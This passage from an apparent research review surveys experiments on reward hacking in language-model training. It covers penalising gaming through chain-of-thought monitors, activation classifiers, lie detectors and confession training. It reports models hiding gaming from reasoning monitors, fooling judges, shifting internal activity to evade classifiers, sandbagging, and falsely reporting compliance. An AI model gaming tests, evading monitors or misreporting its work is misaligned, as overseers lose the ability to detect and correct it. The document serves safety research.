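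- **Conflicting rewards.** Accurate reasoning would lose reward. If tests pay for gaming and a monitor penalises any mention of it, an agent can collect both rewards for a gamed solution only if its reasoning leaves the gaming out. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that the reasoning will become harder to monitor.
- **Unrelated rewards.** The reasoning can satisfy the extra demand and still be accurate. A reward for writing everything in capital letters would change how a plan to game the tests looked, but the plan would still be there to read. The framework predicts no effect on monitoring.
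- **Aligned rewards.** Text that earns the reasoning reward also helps the model reach a good answer. For example, a trainer might reward sound steps in a calculation and penalise faulty ones. Reasoning should stay readable and may become more useful to a monitor.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks: inserting a security flaw into code and tracking the result of a series of coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective when the rewards conflicted and stayed effective when they were unrelated or aligned. Models also learned more slowly under conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation despite applying a penalty. Models tend to begin training with readable reasoning, and a weak or brief penalty may not change that.

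The classification of a penalty on gaming depends on the state of the grader. While a loophole earns the task reward, penalising the agent for mentioning it creates a conflict. If the developer closes the loophole, gaming no longer earns that reward, so the conflict disappears even though the monitor and its penalty haven't changed. Cases in between are harder to classify. On an MBPP problem, honest work and hidden gaming each satisfy both rewards. Which one training reinforces depends on how often the model finds each, which could help explain why Zhou and Tao's runs diverged when only the seed changed.

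The framework covers tasks for which the model needs its written reasoning, and it assumes that this reasoning starts out readable. It applies less to Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task, since a model hardly needs to plan to write too much. Their monitor missed most of the gaming even though they put no reward on the reasoning, which would appear to rule out a conflict.

### Whether to rule out training against a monitor

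The experiments that produced obfuscation share several features, some of which a developer could change, so they may not support the general rule many people take from them, which is never to train against a monitor. The loophole was easy to use and stayed open throughout training, and the monitor did not change while the agent learned to get past it. The edited tests were also visible in the code, but Baker and colleagues showed the monitor only the agent's reasoning so that they could study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. They note that leaving out the agent's actions made such simple hidden gaming possible.

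The gaming also required little reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect complicated shortcuts to be harder for agents to carry out without writing out their reasoning. Penalising that reasoning might then prevent the gaming instead of hiding it, because the agent could no longer plan it. They do not expect this protection to last, since more capable models can do more without written reasoning.

The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from the early phase of Baker and colleagues' training, when the agent did better work and gamed no more than before. Zhou and Tao's three better runs add some support. But in both experiments the researchers could tell that the penalty had worked only because they had a second measure of gaming that the agent was not trained against. A developer with a reliable second measure for every task could use it as the grader and would hardly need the penalty. It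 is more realistic to run the second measure on a sample of tasks and keep its results out of the reward.

Developers who trained on reasoning by accident also provide evidence. OpenAI discovered that some of its grader models had access to the chains of thought of the models they scored. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, assessed OpenAI's investigation in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

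OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage, and Redwood mostly agreed. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed roughly constant. Redwood thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of worrying goals, or something similar. If such signs appeared in only one in a thousand of the affected attempts, a grader could have trained them away without changing the general measure. Commercial training runs are also so large that a tiny fraction of one may involve more training than most published experiments on the subject.

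The accident was a much weaker test than Baker and colleagues' experiment, because the graders were not instructed to punish talk of gaming. Still, it is evidence against the idea that reasoning becomes unreliable whenever it affects the reward. The evidence supports the narrower rule that a developer should not reward an agent for not triggering a reasoning monitor while a loophole the agent knows how to use still earns reward.

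Even a developer who follows the broader rule cannot count on readable reasoning. Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental training of this kind, because models can also learn to reveal little in their reasoning from penalties on their outputs or from the text of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors oversee models through their actions and visible reasoning are weakening. Developers therefore have reason to want other evidence too, such as the agent's own report after a task.

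Using flags only to find and repair loopholes puts far less pressure on the reasoning than a penalty does, but it still puts some, because staff repair the loopholes that the monitor reveals while any gaming it misses continues to earn reward. Baker and colleagues, who used their own monitor this way, had seen no sign that it was making their models' reasoning less open, but they did not establish how much of this pressure would do so.

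## Experiments that penalise gaming seen in outputs or internal activity

A developer can penalise gaming that appears in the model's submitted work, or that a classifier detects in its internal activity as it writes, without penalising the chain of thought. The strongest evidence for punishment comes from experiments that do this. In some, a penalty nearly eliminated gaming and the model solved more problems honestly. In others, most runs ended in gaming even though the monitor had looked fairly accurate before training.

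### Cases where a penalty worked

A penalty is most likely to work when the monitor makes no mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns an arithmetic puzzle into a task where such a monitor is possible. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file that defines the puzzle and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It can game the task by changing the target or by making the test accept any answer. An honest solution changes neither the target nor the test, so the trainer can detect gaming by comparing them with the originals.

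Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained on worked examples, about 1.2% of which were gamed. Without a penalty, it gamed 96% of puzzles after reinforcement learning. Penalties worth between 25% and 75% of the reward brought this below 20%, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly kept rising. Even the mildest penalty worked, although a gamed answer still earned three-quarters of the reward and an honest failure earned nothing. Honest attempts probably succeeded often enough to compete with gaming, since a model trained on the same examples without the gamed ones eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles.

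The effect carried over to other programming tasks, where the usual shortcut was to write the visible tests' answers into the code. On the HumanEval benchmark, the penalties reduced gaming from 38% to as little as 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, still well above the 3% that Khalifa and colleagues measured before any of this training. On a set of LeetCode problems, gaming fell from 14% to 3%.

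A developer who can detect tampering this reliably could usually prevent it, for example by making the test file read-only. Penalties are more useful when detection requires some judgement. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activity as it wrote code, using 133,009 labelled attempts at programming problems. They then trained the model on similar problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests minus a penalty that grew with the classifier's score.

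Without the penalty, the model gamed the task in 82–91% of its passing solutions. With a maximum penalty of 2 or 10, this fell to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. Many of these honest programs were still faulty, but the share of attempts that also passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

A penalty from a text classifier, which scored the words in the code, did much worse. At first, the classifier gave a gamed solution a higher score than an honest one in 96% of comparisons. By step 240 it did so in only 14%, and gaming had returned to 46% of passing attempts. The model had changed how its gaming looked in the code, but the internal-activity classifier, which had played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of the gamed solutions.

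However, Jiang and colleagues tested their classifier under favourable conditions. They trained it on the same model doing the same kind of task, and they prompted the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". Gaming may be easier to recognise when a prompt encourages it than when a model discovers it on its own.

### Why accurate monitors failed

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without prompting it to game. They switched off its chain of thought and used the programming, medical chat and biography tasks described earlier. The biography reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them.

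For comparison, the researchers measured the model before training. They also trained it with the loophole closed and, separately, with the loophole open but unmonitored. They counted a programming run as gamed if gamed solutions outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's success rate fell below half its level before training. All ten unmonitored programming runs met this definition.

The two main monitors resembled what a developer might have before knowing about a loophole. One was a classifier trained on general examples of deception, unrelated to the programming task. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, prompted with a general description of gaming. On a test set of programming answers, the classifier was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. A flag reduced the model's reward by 3.0, the same amount that a correct solution added.

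Most runs ended in gaming under either monitor. The models trained against the judge finished slightly better at programming than the untrained model, and those trained against the classifier finished slightly worse. Both groups were far worse at programming than the models trained with the loophole closed.

To test whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit, whereas random mistakes let through every kind of gamed answer equally often.

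The 90% monitor also gives gaming a lower average reward than honest work. A gamed answer gets 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so it averages 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8. When gaming typically starts, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 before false alarms. If the monitor wrongly deducts 3.0 from 10% of honest attempts, that average falls to about 1.25.

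The same arithmetic shows how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. If its accuracy is a and the model solves a share s of problems, gaming earns 3.5 − 3a and honest work earns 3s + 0.5 − 3(1 − a). Honest work earns more when a is greater than 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% for a model that solves 35% of problems. At 70% accuracy, gaming earns 1.4 and honest work earns 0.65. A monitor this inaccurate did no worse than the real ones, which suggests that the real ones lost much of their protection once the model trained against them.

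The model fooled the judge by surrounding gamed answers with explanations and other signs of legitimacy, even though the judge's prompt warned against trusting them. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A second language model used to check the first may therefore miss the same things.

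More capable judges were no more accurate than weaker ones before training, but they lost less accuracy as the model trained. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Having the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

The model first evaded the classifier by exploiting mistakes the classifier already made. Once gaming was common, the model's internal activity also changed in a way that lowered the classifier's scores for the same text. This second kind of evasion is more worrying because it can break a monitoring tool without visibly changing the answers.

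A classifier trained on gamed answers from three earlier runs prevented gaming much better than the general classifier. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the new classifier, no gaming broke out and the internal activity did not shift. In seven new runs of the same task with the problems in a different order, the classifier still suppressed gaming, but the activity shifted about as much as it had under the general classifier. The suppression of gaming fits Jiang and colleagues' results, but the shift in activity shows that a low gaming rate does not prove that the monitor still works.

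### How strong a penalty should be

A penalty can be too small to reduce gaming even if the monitor catches every case. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a passing solution earned 1 and a failing one earned 0. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, a gamed solution that the classifier recognised with full confidence still earned 0.5, more than an honest failure. After 120 steps, 81% of the model's passing solutions were gamed, about the same as with no penalty. With a maximum penalty of 1, a gamed solution recognised with full confidence earned the same as an honest failure, and 30% of passing solutions were gamed.

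With more training, gaming disappeared under the maximum penalty of 1. With an alternative classifier, gaming still accounted for 51% of passing solutions. This classifier adds a question about whether the model answered truthfully and reads the model's activity as it processes a fixed answer of "Yes", a method used earlier in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). At a maximum penalty of 10, both classifiers kept gaming near zero, so the choice between them mattered less once the penalty was large enough.

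Wong and colleagues tested a wider range of penalty strengths by varying the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor raised a flag, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the monitor's score. They measured strength as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before gaming emerged. Stronger settings produced fewer gamed or collapsed runs, with a correlation of −0.65. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce gaming, and the model did not need to evade the monitor because gaming still brought enough reward despite the penalties.

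Strong penalties increased the shift in internal activity, but this correlation was weaker (−0.24). They could also ruin the model. When the penalty rose with the score to a maximum of twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed. In a typical case, the classifier penalised most answers, including honest ones. A short program that made no attempt at the problem escaped the penalty, so it scored better than an honest failure and training reinforced it. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed.

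A strong penalty can appear completely successful while the classifier becomes worse at detecting gaming. In one run, the model never gamed. The classifier was so sensitive at the start that it flagged about 60% of answers, all false alarms, and by the end it flagged almost nothing. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on a collection of gamed answers, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered a loophole later in training, its developer would have been much less likely to notice.

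### Penalising flagged attempts or dropping them

Screening puts less pressure on the model than a penalty. When Wong and colleagues used their classifier for screening, the shift in internal activity disappeared. Some runs still ended in gaming because the model exploited mistakes that the classifier had made from the start. With judges, screening worked no better than a penalty.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. In four of ten runs, the model learned to game although the trainer removed every attempt labelled as gaming. The labels did not cover attempts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and those attempts earned the full reward. Training therefore reinforced overwriting the tests along with correct work, and the model came to overwrite them on problems it could not solve as well.

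A developer could avoid this by flagging every attempted shortcut, whether or not it succeeds, as Jiang and colleagues did when labelling their data. Classifiers they trained only on successful gaming often gave failed shortcuts lower scores than honest work. Those failures matter in training because a model that keeps trying a shortcut may later find a version that works.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to penalties. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on perfect labels kept gaming at about 0%, while screening with the same labels allowed 0.9%. Across all the monitors in the post, gaming exceeded 20% after four screening runs but only one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, though, screening did less damage to programming ability, leaving it 2.3 percentage points higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of the research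 covering the programming and medical tasks, found that the best methods matched training without a loophole and caused no significant increase in gaming.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the later results were worse. The 2025 experiments used three runs per setting and 200 steps, while the 2026 programming experiments used ten runs and 400 steps. The earlier classifier had also been trained on examples of the same loophole. When the penalty was based on that classifier, gaming occurred in none of the three runs, which is similar to the result for the specialised classifier in the later study. A penalty is therefore easier to justify when the developer already has examples of the gaming, and screening when the classifier has to recognise something new.

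Screening out too many attempts causes a different problem. In one of the 2025 runs, the classifier became less accurate and dropped more than half of all attempts. The gamed attempts it missed then made up most of what remained, so they influenced the model more.

Filtering may work better before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues removed gamed solutions from the worked examples their model learned from first. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, without any penalty, and honest performance was the best of any method they tried. This requires checking each example reliably, but only once. Filtering would not help with a model that discovers the shortcut by itself, as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did in the same study.

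### When lie detectors make models honest

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied lying, which raises the same question about training against a classifier. Each of their roughly 65,000 examples contains some facts, a question about them, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used the detector to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. Undetected lies scored highest to represent human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice it is false.

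If the detector catches a share d of lies, lying earns an average reward of 2 − 3d, which is less than the reward for telling the truth when d is more than a third. In the experiments, however, GRPO produced mostly deceptive models unless the detector caught more than about 70% to 75% of lies. One model trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers. Another, trained against a detector that caught 95%, lied in 8%.

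As with hidden gaming in the payoff model, the relevant catch rate is for the least detectable lies the model finds as it tries different answers. The average catch rate, measured on lies not adapted to the detector, can be far higher.

Cundy and Gleave found two ways to limit this search. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on a fixed set of paired answers, so the model cannot try out new lies. With realistic detectors, models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers. The other was to subtract more reward when the model moved away from an honest reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong deduction brought lying close to zero, but with a very weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

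Both remedies have drawbacks. Methods that let a model explore usually produce more capable models, and developers of reasoning models have been weakening the tie to a reference model. But a weak tie did not always cause evasion. Jiang and colleagues' large penalty kept gaming below 3% even when the tie was a thousandth of its usual strength.

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activity of the original model, which training did not change, so the trained models could evade it only by changing the text of their answers. Wong and colleagues ran their classifier on the network being trained, which they consider more realistic for large-scale training, but this allowed the activity itself to shift.

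Wong and colleagues take their measure of the shift from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. It compares the classifier's scores when the trained network and the original network process the same answer. By their account, Taufeeque and colleagues had found that training against a classifier could lead to either honesty or obfuscation, and had seen internal activity move away from the classifier when the training algorithm could use the classifier's own calculations to adjust the network. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty, which gives the network only a score, was enough to produce the same effect.

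The score could fall even without the penalty, because reinforcement learning on a task with a loophole might itself change what the network represents as deceptive and so make the classifier outdated. Two of Wong and colleagues' results suggest that this was not the whole explanation. The shift appeared mainly at and just before the layer that the classifier read. It was also absent when the same classifier screened attempts, even though some of those runs ended in gaming too.

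A developer can rule out this kind of shift by having a frozen copy of the original model process each answer and running the classifier on the copy. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used this method to discourage models from padding their reasoning after they had settled on an answer. On programming problems, the share of padded responses fell from 27% to 8%, and the classifier could still separate padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly after training. Padding is an easier target than gaming because a model can stop padding without doing worse on the task.

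*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also used a frozen copy to reward a model for retracting or correcting facts it had invented. The complete system reduced invented facts by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model inventing fewer facts in the first place. The rest depended on classifiers that kept running after training and prompted the model to reconsider.

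### Easier problems and better monitors

The break-even formula suggests that raising the success rate of honest attempts can also make a penalty work. If the model honestly solves 20% of problems, a monitor with random errors must be more than 90% accurate. At 49%, the threshold falls to about 76%. GRPO reinforces shortcuts most strongly when honest success is rare, so easier problems also weaken that reinforcement.

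Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of their programming problems with easier ones. All the unmonitored runs ended in gaming on the standard set, where the starting success rate was 20%, compared with 60% of them on the easiest set, where it was 49%. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, gaming also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed gaming beyond the end of training. Developers cannot always use easier problems, because those a model usually fails are often the ones worth training on.

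For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues combined easier training examples with monitors that flagged more readily. They used a stronger judge and switched from using the classifier as a penalty to using it for screening. The table shows the change in gaming compared with training without a monitor.

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Classifier | No reduction | Down 22.4 percentage points |
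| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Classifier | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs brought gaming down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not lower medical accuracy, while the classifier lowered it by 1.2 points. At the setting that worked best, the medical classifier caught 75% of gamed answers in a test set but also wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Training still worked despite discarding that much honest work because the model had plenty of other attempts to learn from.

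The biography classifier failed because it often missed the kind of invention that training produced. It caught 68% of gamed biographies in a test set, but only about 30% of those produced as gaming emerged during training. Wong and colleagues also used labelled examples from the medical and biography tasks to decide how readily the classifiers should flag an answer. A developer who does not know what form the gaming will take would have no such examples.

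The improved judge had the largest effect of any monitor on these two tasks, but it did not make up for the faulty reward. Before training, a fact-checker could confirm 23% of the claims in the model's biographies. The share was 11% after unmonitored training, 32% after training with the improved judge, and 49% when Wong and colleagues instead corrected the reward so that the number of facts no longer counted double.

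## Experiments that pay for an honest report after the task

The monitors in those experiments had to find the gaming themselves, and training often made it harder to recognise. In a confession, the model reports the gaming instead. The main public evidence on training models to confess comes from OpenAI's January 2026 post by Barak and colleagues and the authors' public exchanges with critics. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has studied similar training, doubted that it was making OpenAI's models more honest, and the authors accepted part of his argument.

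### How confession training works

After the usual grader has scored the model's answer, the model receives a message requesting a confession in a fixed format. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, including any that the prompt only implied, and explains whether its answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties, such as ambiguous instructions, safety issues and judgement calls. Another language model, the judge, scores the confession for accuracy. That score does not change the reward for the task.

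The judge works without an answer key, so a developer can request confessions on any training task instead of building special tests of honesty. According to Barak and colleagues, this means honesty training can grow along with the rest of training, and the model does not learn to be honest only in situations that look like safety tests. The judge also does not see the chain of thought, so the confession reward puts no direct pressure on the reasoning behind the answer.

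Scoring the report separately also avoids a problem that arises when a model admits failure in the answer itself. If a model fails a task and says so, GRPO discourages the admission along with the rest of the below-average attempt. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, looked for this effect in small models rewarded only for solving puzzles. In all 517 groups of attempts where the effect could arise, it discouraged admitting failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, they excluded the admission from the update, and the rate of admission rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

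### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

The confession judge is as fallible as the task's grader, so a model that has learned to fool one might learn to fool the other. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is the easier way to earn the confession reward. They do not claim that the judge is impossible to fool, and they point out that a developer with such a judge would not need confessions. As in the payoff model, the judge only has to accept honest confessions more often than false denials.

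They expect honest confessions to clear that bar easily. A model that can't write a working program can still point to the line that overwrites the tests, so an honest confession is easy to write even when the task is hard. It is also easy to check, because the judge can look at that line instead of searching the whole program for faults. By this argument, confessions should work best for blatant, deliberate gaming, which leaves the clearest evidence. In their experiments, the model was indeed more likely to give an inaccurate confession when it was confused about what it had done than when it had broken the rules on purpose.

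The outcome depends on the most convincing lie the model can find, as with the lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave tested. Barak accepted in the discussion that a model able to predict perfectly which statements the judge would believe might learn to make those statements. But he argued that a model less sure of the judge does better to admit what it did wrong, since it can supply evidence of it.

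### A judge that could not count

Barak and colleagues tested the argument by using the same weak judge to grade the task and the confession. The prompts set a word count for each sentence of the answer. One asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's true length.

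The model wrote in its reasoning about the chef's letter that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if those counts were correct. When asked for a confession, it reported that it had described the sport but had not met the sentence-length objective. It mentioned the labels and added that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

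As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. Gabriel Wu, one of the post's authors, said in a discussion that the judge had caught about half of them at the start. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. A model could reach that figure on failed answers by always confessing to failure, but the confessions were also accurate when the answer had met the limits, more so than the judge's verdicts on the task.

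This is the most direct evidence for the easiest-path argument, because the same weak judge had two jobs and became less reliable at one while the model learned to be truthful in the other. It is also a favourable case, because the judge only had to count the words in a sentence that the confession identified, and few kinds of gaming are so easy to point to. The experiment did not include a run in which the model learned the same task without a reward for confessing, so some or all of the improvement might have happened anyway.

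### What changed after training

For the January post, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. They used tests unlike the training tasks, each built around a particular fault, such as gaming, invented facts or disobeyed instructions. A separate judge received a definition of the fault and sorted the confessions into five categories:

- the confession named the fault as the reason that an objective had failed
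- it mentioned the fault elsewhere, for example among the uncertainties
- it discussed the fault but was unsure whether it had occurred
- it did not mention the fault
- it denied the fault.

If the fault had occurred, only the first category counted as a good confession. If it had not, the last two did.

Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because the untrained model already denied the fault or left it out most of the time. In most of the tests where the fault had occurred, the trained model was much more likely to name it as the reason for a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

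The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, so it had a reason to answer some questions wrongly. After training, fewer of its confessions fell into the top category. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that most were borderline. In those, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it did this to stay under the threshold.

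A critic replied that this result deserved more attention than the post gave it. Researchers usually cannot tell a hidden motive from honest confusion. For sandbagging they have other evidence, because experiments that removed the threat to deployment had shown that this threat changed how OpenAI's o3 behaved, even when the model's reasoning contained more innocent explanations. Barak agreed that confessions reveal what a model did better than why it did it. He thought the result might depend partly on how the test defined the fault, and said that OpenAI planned to look into it.

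Developers could easily miss a model becoming less open about its motives. Gaming damages a model's work, so they have commercial reasons to check whether confessions reveal it, but they have less reason to check whether the same training has made the model less open about something that doesn't affect its performance.

### Whether the models became more honest

Marks questioned what the training had improved. He argued that training a model to be honest helps only where it would otherwise have lied. He expected this on general grounds, and a researcher from another team had privately told him of a supporting result. In that team's experiment, training a model to report honestly on its answers had almost no effect on later tests unless the training also taught it to lie in some of those answers. OpenAI's training tasks gave the model no obvious reason to lie in its confessions, and the untrained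 model already confessed fairly well. The researchers had examined the trained model's inaccurate confessions and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. At Marks's request, Wu's team ran the same analysis on the model before training and again found no deliberate omissions, so the examples they examined contained no lying for the training to remove.

Marks first suspected that the model had merely learned to write what the training judge scored highly. Wu pointed out that the tests used a different judge with different instructions. The training judge scored a report's general accuracy, while the test judge checked a narrow point, such as whether the report suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. Marks withdrew his explanation and came to think that training had made the model more thorough, or generally better at writing this kind of report.

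Wu described how judge-pleasing could still play a part. The training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, so the model wrote at length, and a longer report contains more sentences that another judge might read as an admission. If so, admissions should also become more common when the model had done nothing wrong, and on some tests they did, slightly. There were few false admissions, but the reward appears to have produced some of them, even though nobody had intended to reward admissions as such.

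Barak acknowledged that his team had not chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions and that GPT-5-Thinking, the model they trained, confessed quite well without training. But he maintained that its confessions had become better and more precise. Wu thought Marks's explanation might be right but did not rule out that honesty had also improved. Marks considered greater thoroughness a useful result.

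For a developer looking for flaws in training tasks, it may not matter much whether training made a model more honest or only more thorough, since a more thorough report reveals more gaming either way. The difference matters when a model has something to gain by lying, because training that only made it more thorough gives no reason to expect an honest report in that situation.

### The experiment that would decide it

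Wu offered the word-count experiment as a counterexample, because the model's confessions became more accurate even though it had learned to mislead the task judge. Marks replied that what the result showed depended on a comparison run that had not been done, with the same task reward but no reward for confessing. For that run, Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate, and Barak expected accuracy to stay flat instead of rising. Marks weakly expected accuracy to improve anyway, because in his own unpublished experiments, models that learned to game coding tasks had seemed to get better at recognising gaming. Barak said the team would consider the run but could not promise it because it was technically awkward.

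One such run might not settle the question, because any of the three predictions could come true by chance. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle 20 times, rewarding only correct answers. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. The average admission rate, 63%, was close to the starting model's 68%, with ten runs ending above that and ten below. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only the rounding errors, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%.

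Feng and colleagues used much smaller models than OpenAI did, and they measured admissions that the model made in its answer, without a separate request. But another of their results suggests a benefit of confession training that Marks's objection doesn't address. They trained models on examples that sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt determined when. After reinforcement learning, some models never used the phrase and others used it in 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase belonged, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. A reward for confessing might likewise make admissions more consistent across training runs, even if the average hardly changed.

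Marks also proposed testing the training more broadly, in a setting where a model without it confesses dishonestly. Such settings are not hard to find. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures how often persistent agents break rules in realistic work environments and analyzes what they wrote in their final reports. The table gives the results for five of the models that broke rules most often.

| Model | Violations examined | Falsely reported compliance | Described the action without calling it a violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
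|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Models that broke fewer rules were more open about their violations. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never falsely reported compliance, though the analysis covered only 15 of their runs combined. This pattern is unfortunate for developers because the agents that most need watching give the least reliable reports.

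An agent that gives a false report may be lying, or it may not have noticed the violation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines this in agents that cheated on coding tasks. In 34% of the cheating episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Some of the agents that recognised the problem in their reasoning then kept quiet about it or misdescribed the code to the user. A trainer could test whether rewarding confessions on such tasks eliminates the false reports.

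These were ordinary reports to a user, and a direct request for a confession might have revealed more. However, a separate form does not guarantee new information. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the model had to fill in a record of its own conduct while writing its answer, without any training to do so honestly, and the record mirrored the answer. Marks wanted to know whether the special format of OpenAI's confessions made any difference, and suggested comparing it with an ordinary follow-up question asking for a confession.

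### A small reproduction

An independent researcher repeated the word-count task on a much smaller scale, with Qwen3-8B. Over 100 training steps, the model's confessions became more truthful, while it became slightly better at fooling the weak judge of the task. The result resembles OpenAI's, but it is little evidence for or against the easiest-path argument. A simple program counted the words and scored the confessions, so the model had no fallible confession judge to deceive.

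The researcher also partly caused the gaming. The small model did not discover the trick with the brackets, so the researcher prompted it to write each sentence's word count after the sentence. Before any training, it copied in the required number in 95% of answers, possibly out of confusion. The test at each stage covered only 64 answers.

In a more informative side experiment, the researcher told models without confession training to number every word before reporting on their answers, and most of the inaccurate confessions disappeared. Those models had apparently not checked their work, which fits Marks's view that greater care can improve confessions. The trained model's honesty also held up when the researcher warned it in the prompt that failed answers would count against its score. When the researcher instead ordered it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, only about 3%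 of its confessions about failed answers were honest, and training did not change that.

### When a report finds nothing wrong

The easiest-path argument depends on the judge having a specific fault to check. If the model reports that everything is fine, or presents a trivial fault as the worst one in the attempt, the judge has to search for anything the report might have left out, which can be as hard as grading the task.

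One critic expected this to become a serious problem with more capable models, whose faults people may struggle to notice. For example, an agent might interfere with a measurement so that a failed experiment looks successful. A model could learn to report what a person would conclude from the visible results, even without any plan to deceive, because much of what language models learn to do is imitate human judgements.

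In the critic's hypothetical example, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering by itself, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the report as inaccurate. The judge then accepts 95% of honest confessions but 99.9% of reports that leave the tampering out. Honesty is no longer the easiest way to earn the reward, even though the judge is right about nearly every honest confession.

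In reply, Barak said that OpenAI was trying out judges with more computing time than the model they assess, and a heavy penalty for leaving tampering or a judgement call out of a confession. In the critic's example, if an accepted report earns 1 and a misunderstood one earns 0, an honest confession earns 0.95 on average. Hiding the tampering earns 0.999 minus a thousandth of the penalty, so with the penalty alone, honesty earns more only if the penalty exceeds 49. If extra computing time raised the judge's chance of noticing the tampering to 5%, any penalty would be enough. A better judge is therefore more promising than a heavy penalty, though it brings back the difficulty of checking the whole task.

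Another suggestion was to plant subtle loopholes in training tasks. The developer would know where they were, and so could reward confessions to gaming that a judge would otherwise miss. This works only if the model also confesses to exploiting loopholes that nobody planted, and a capable model might be able to tell which ones were planted.

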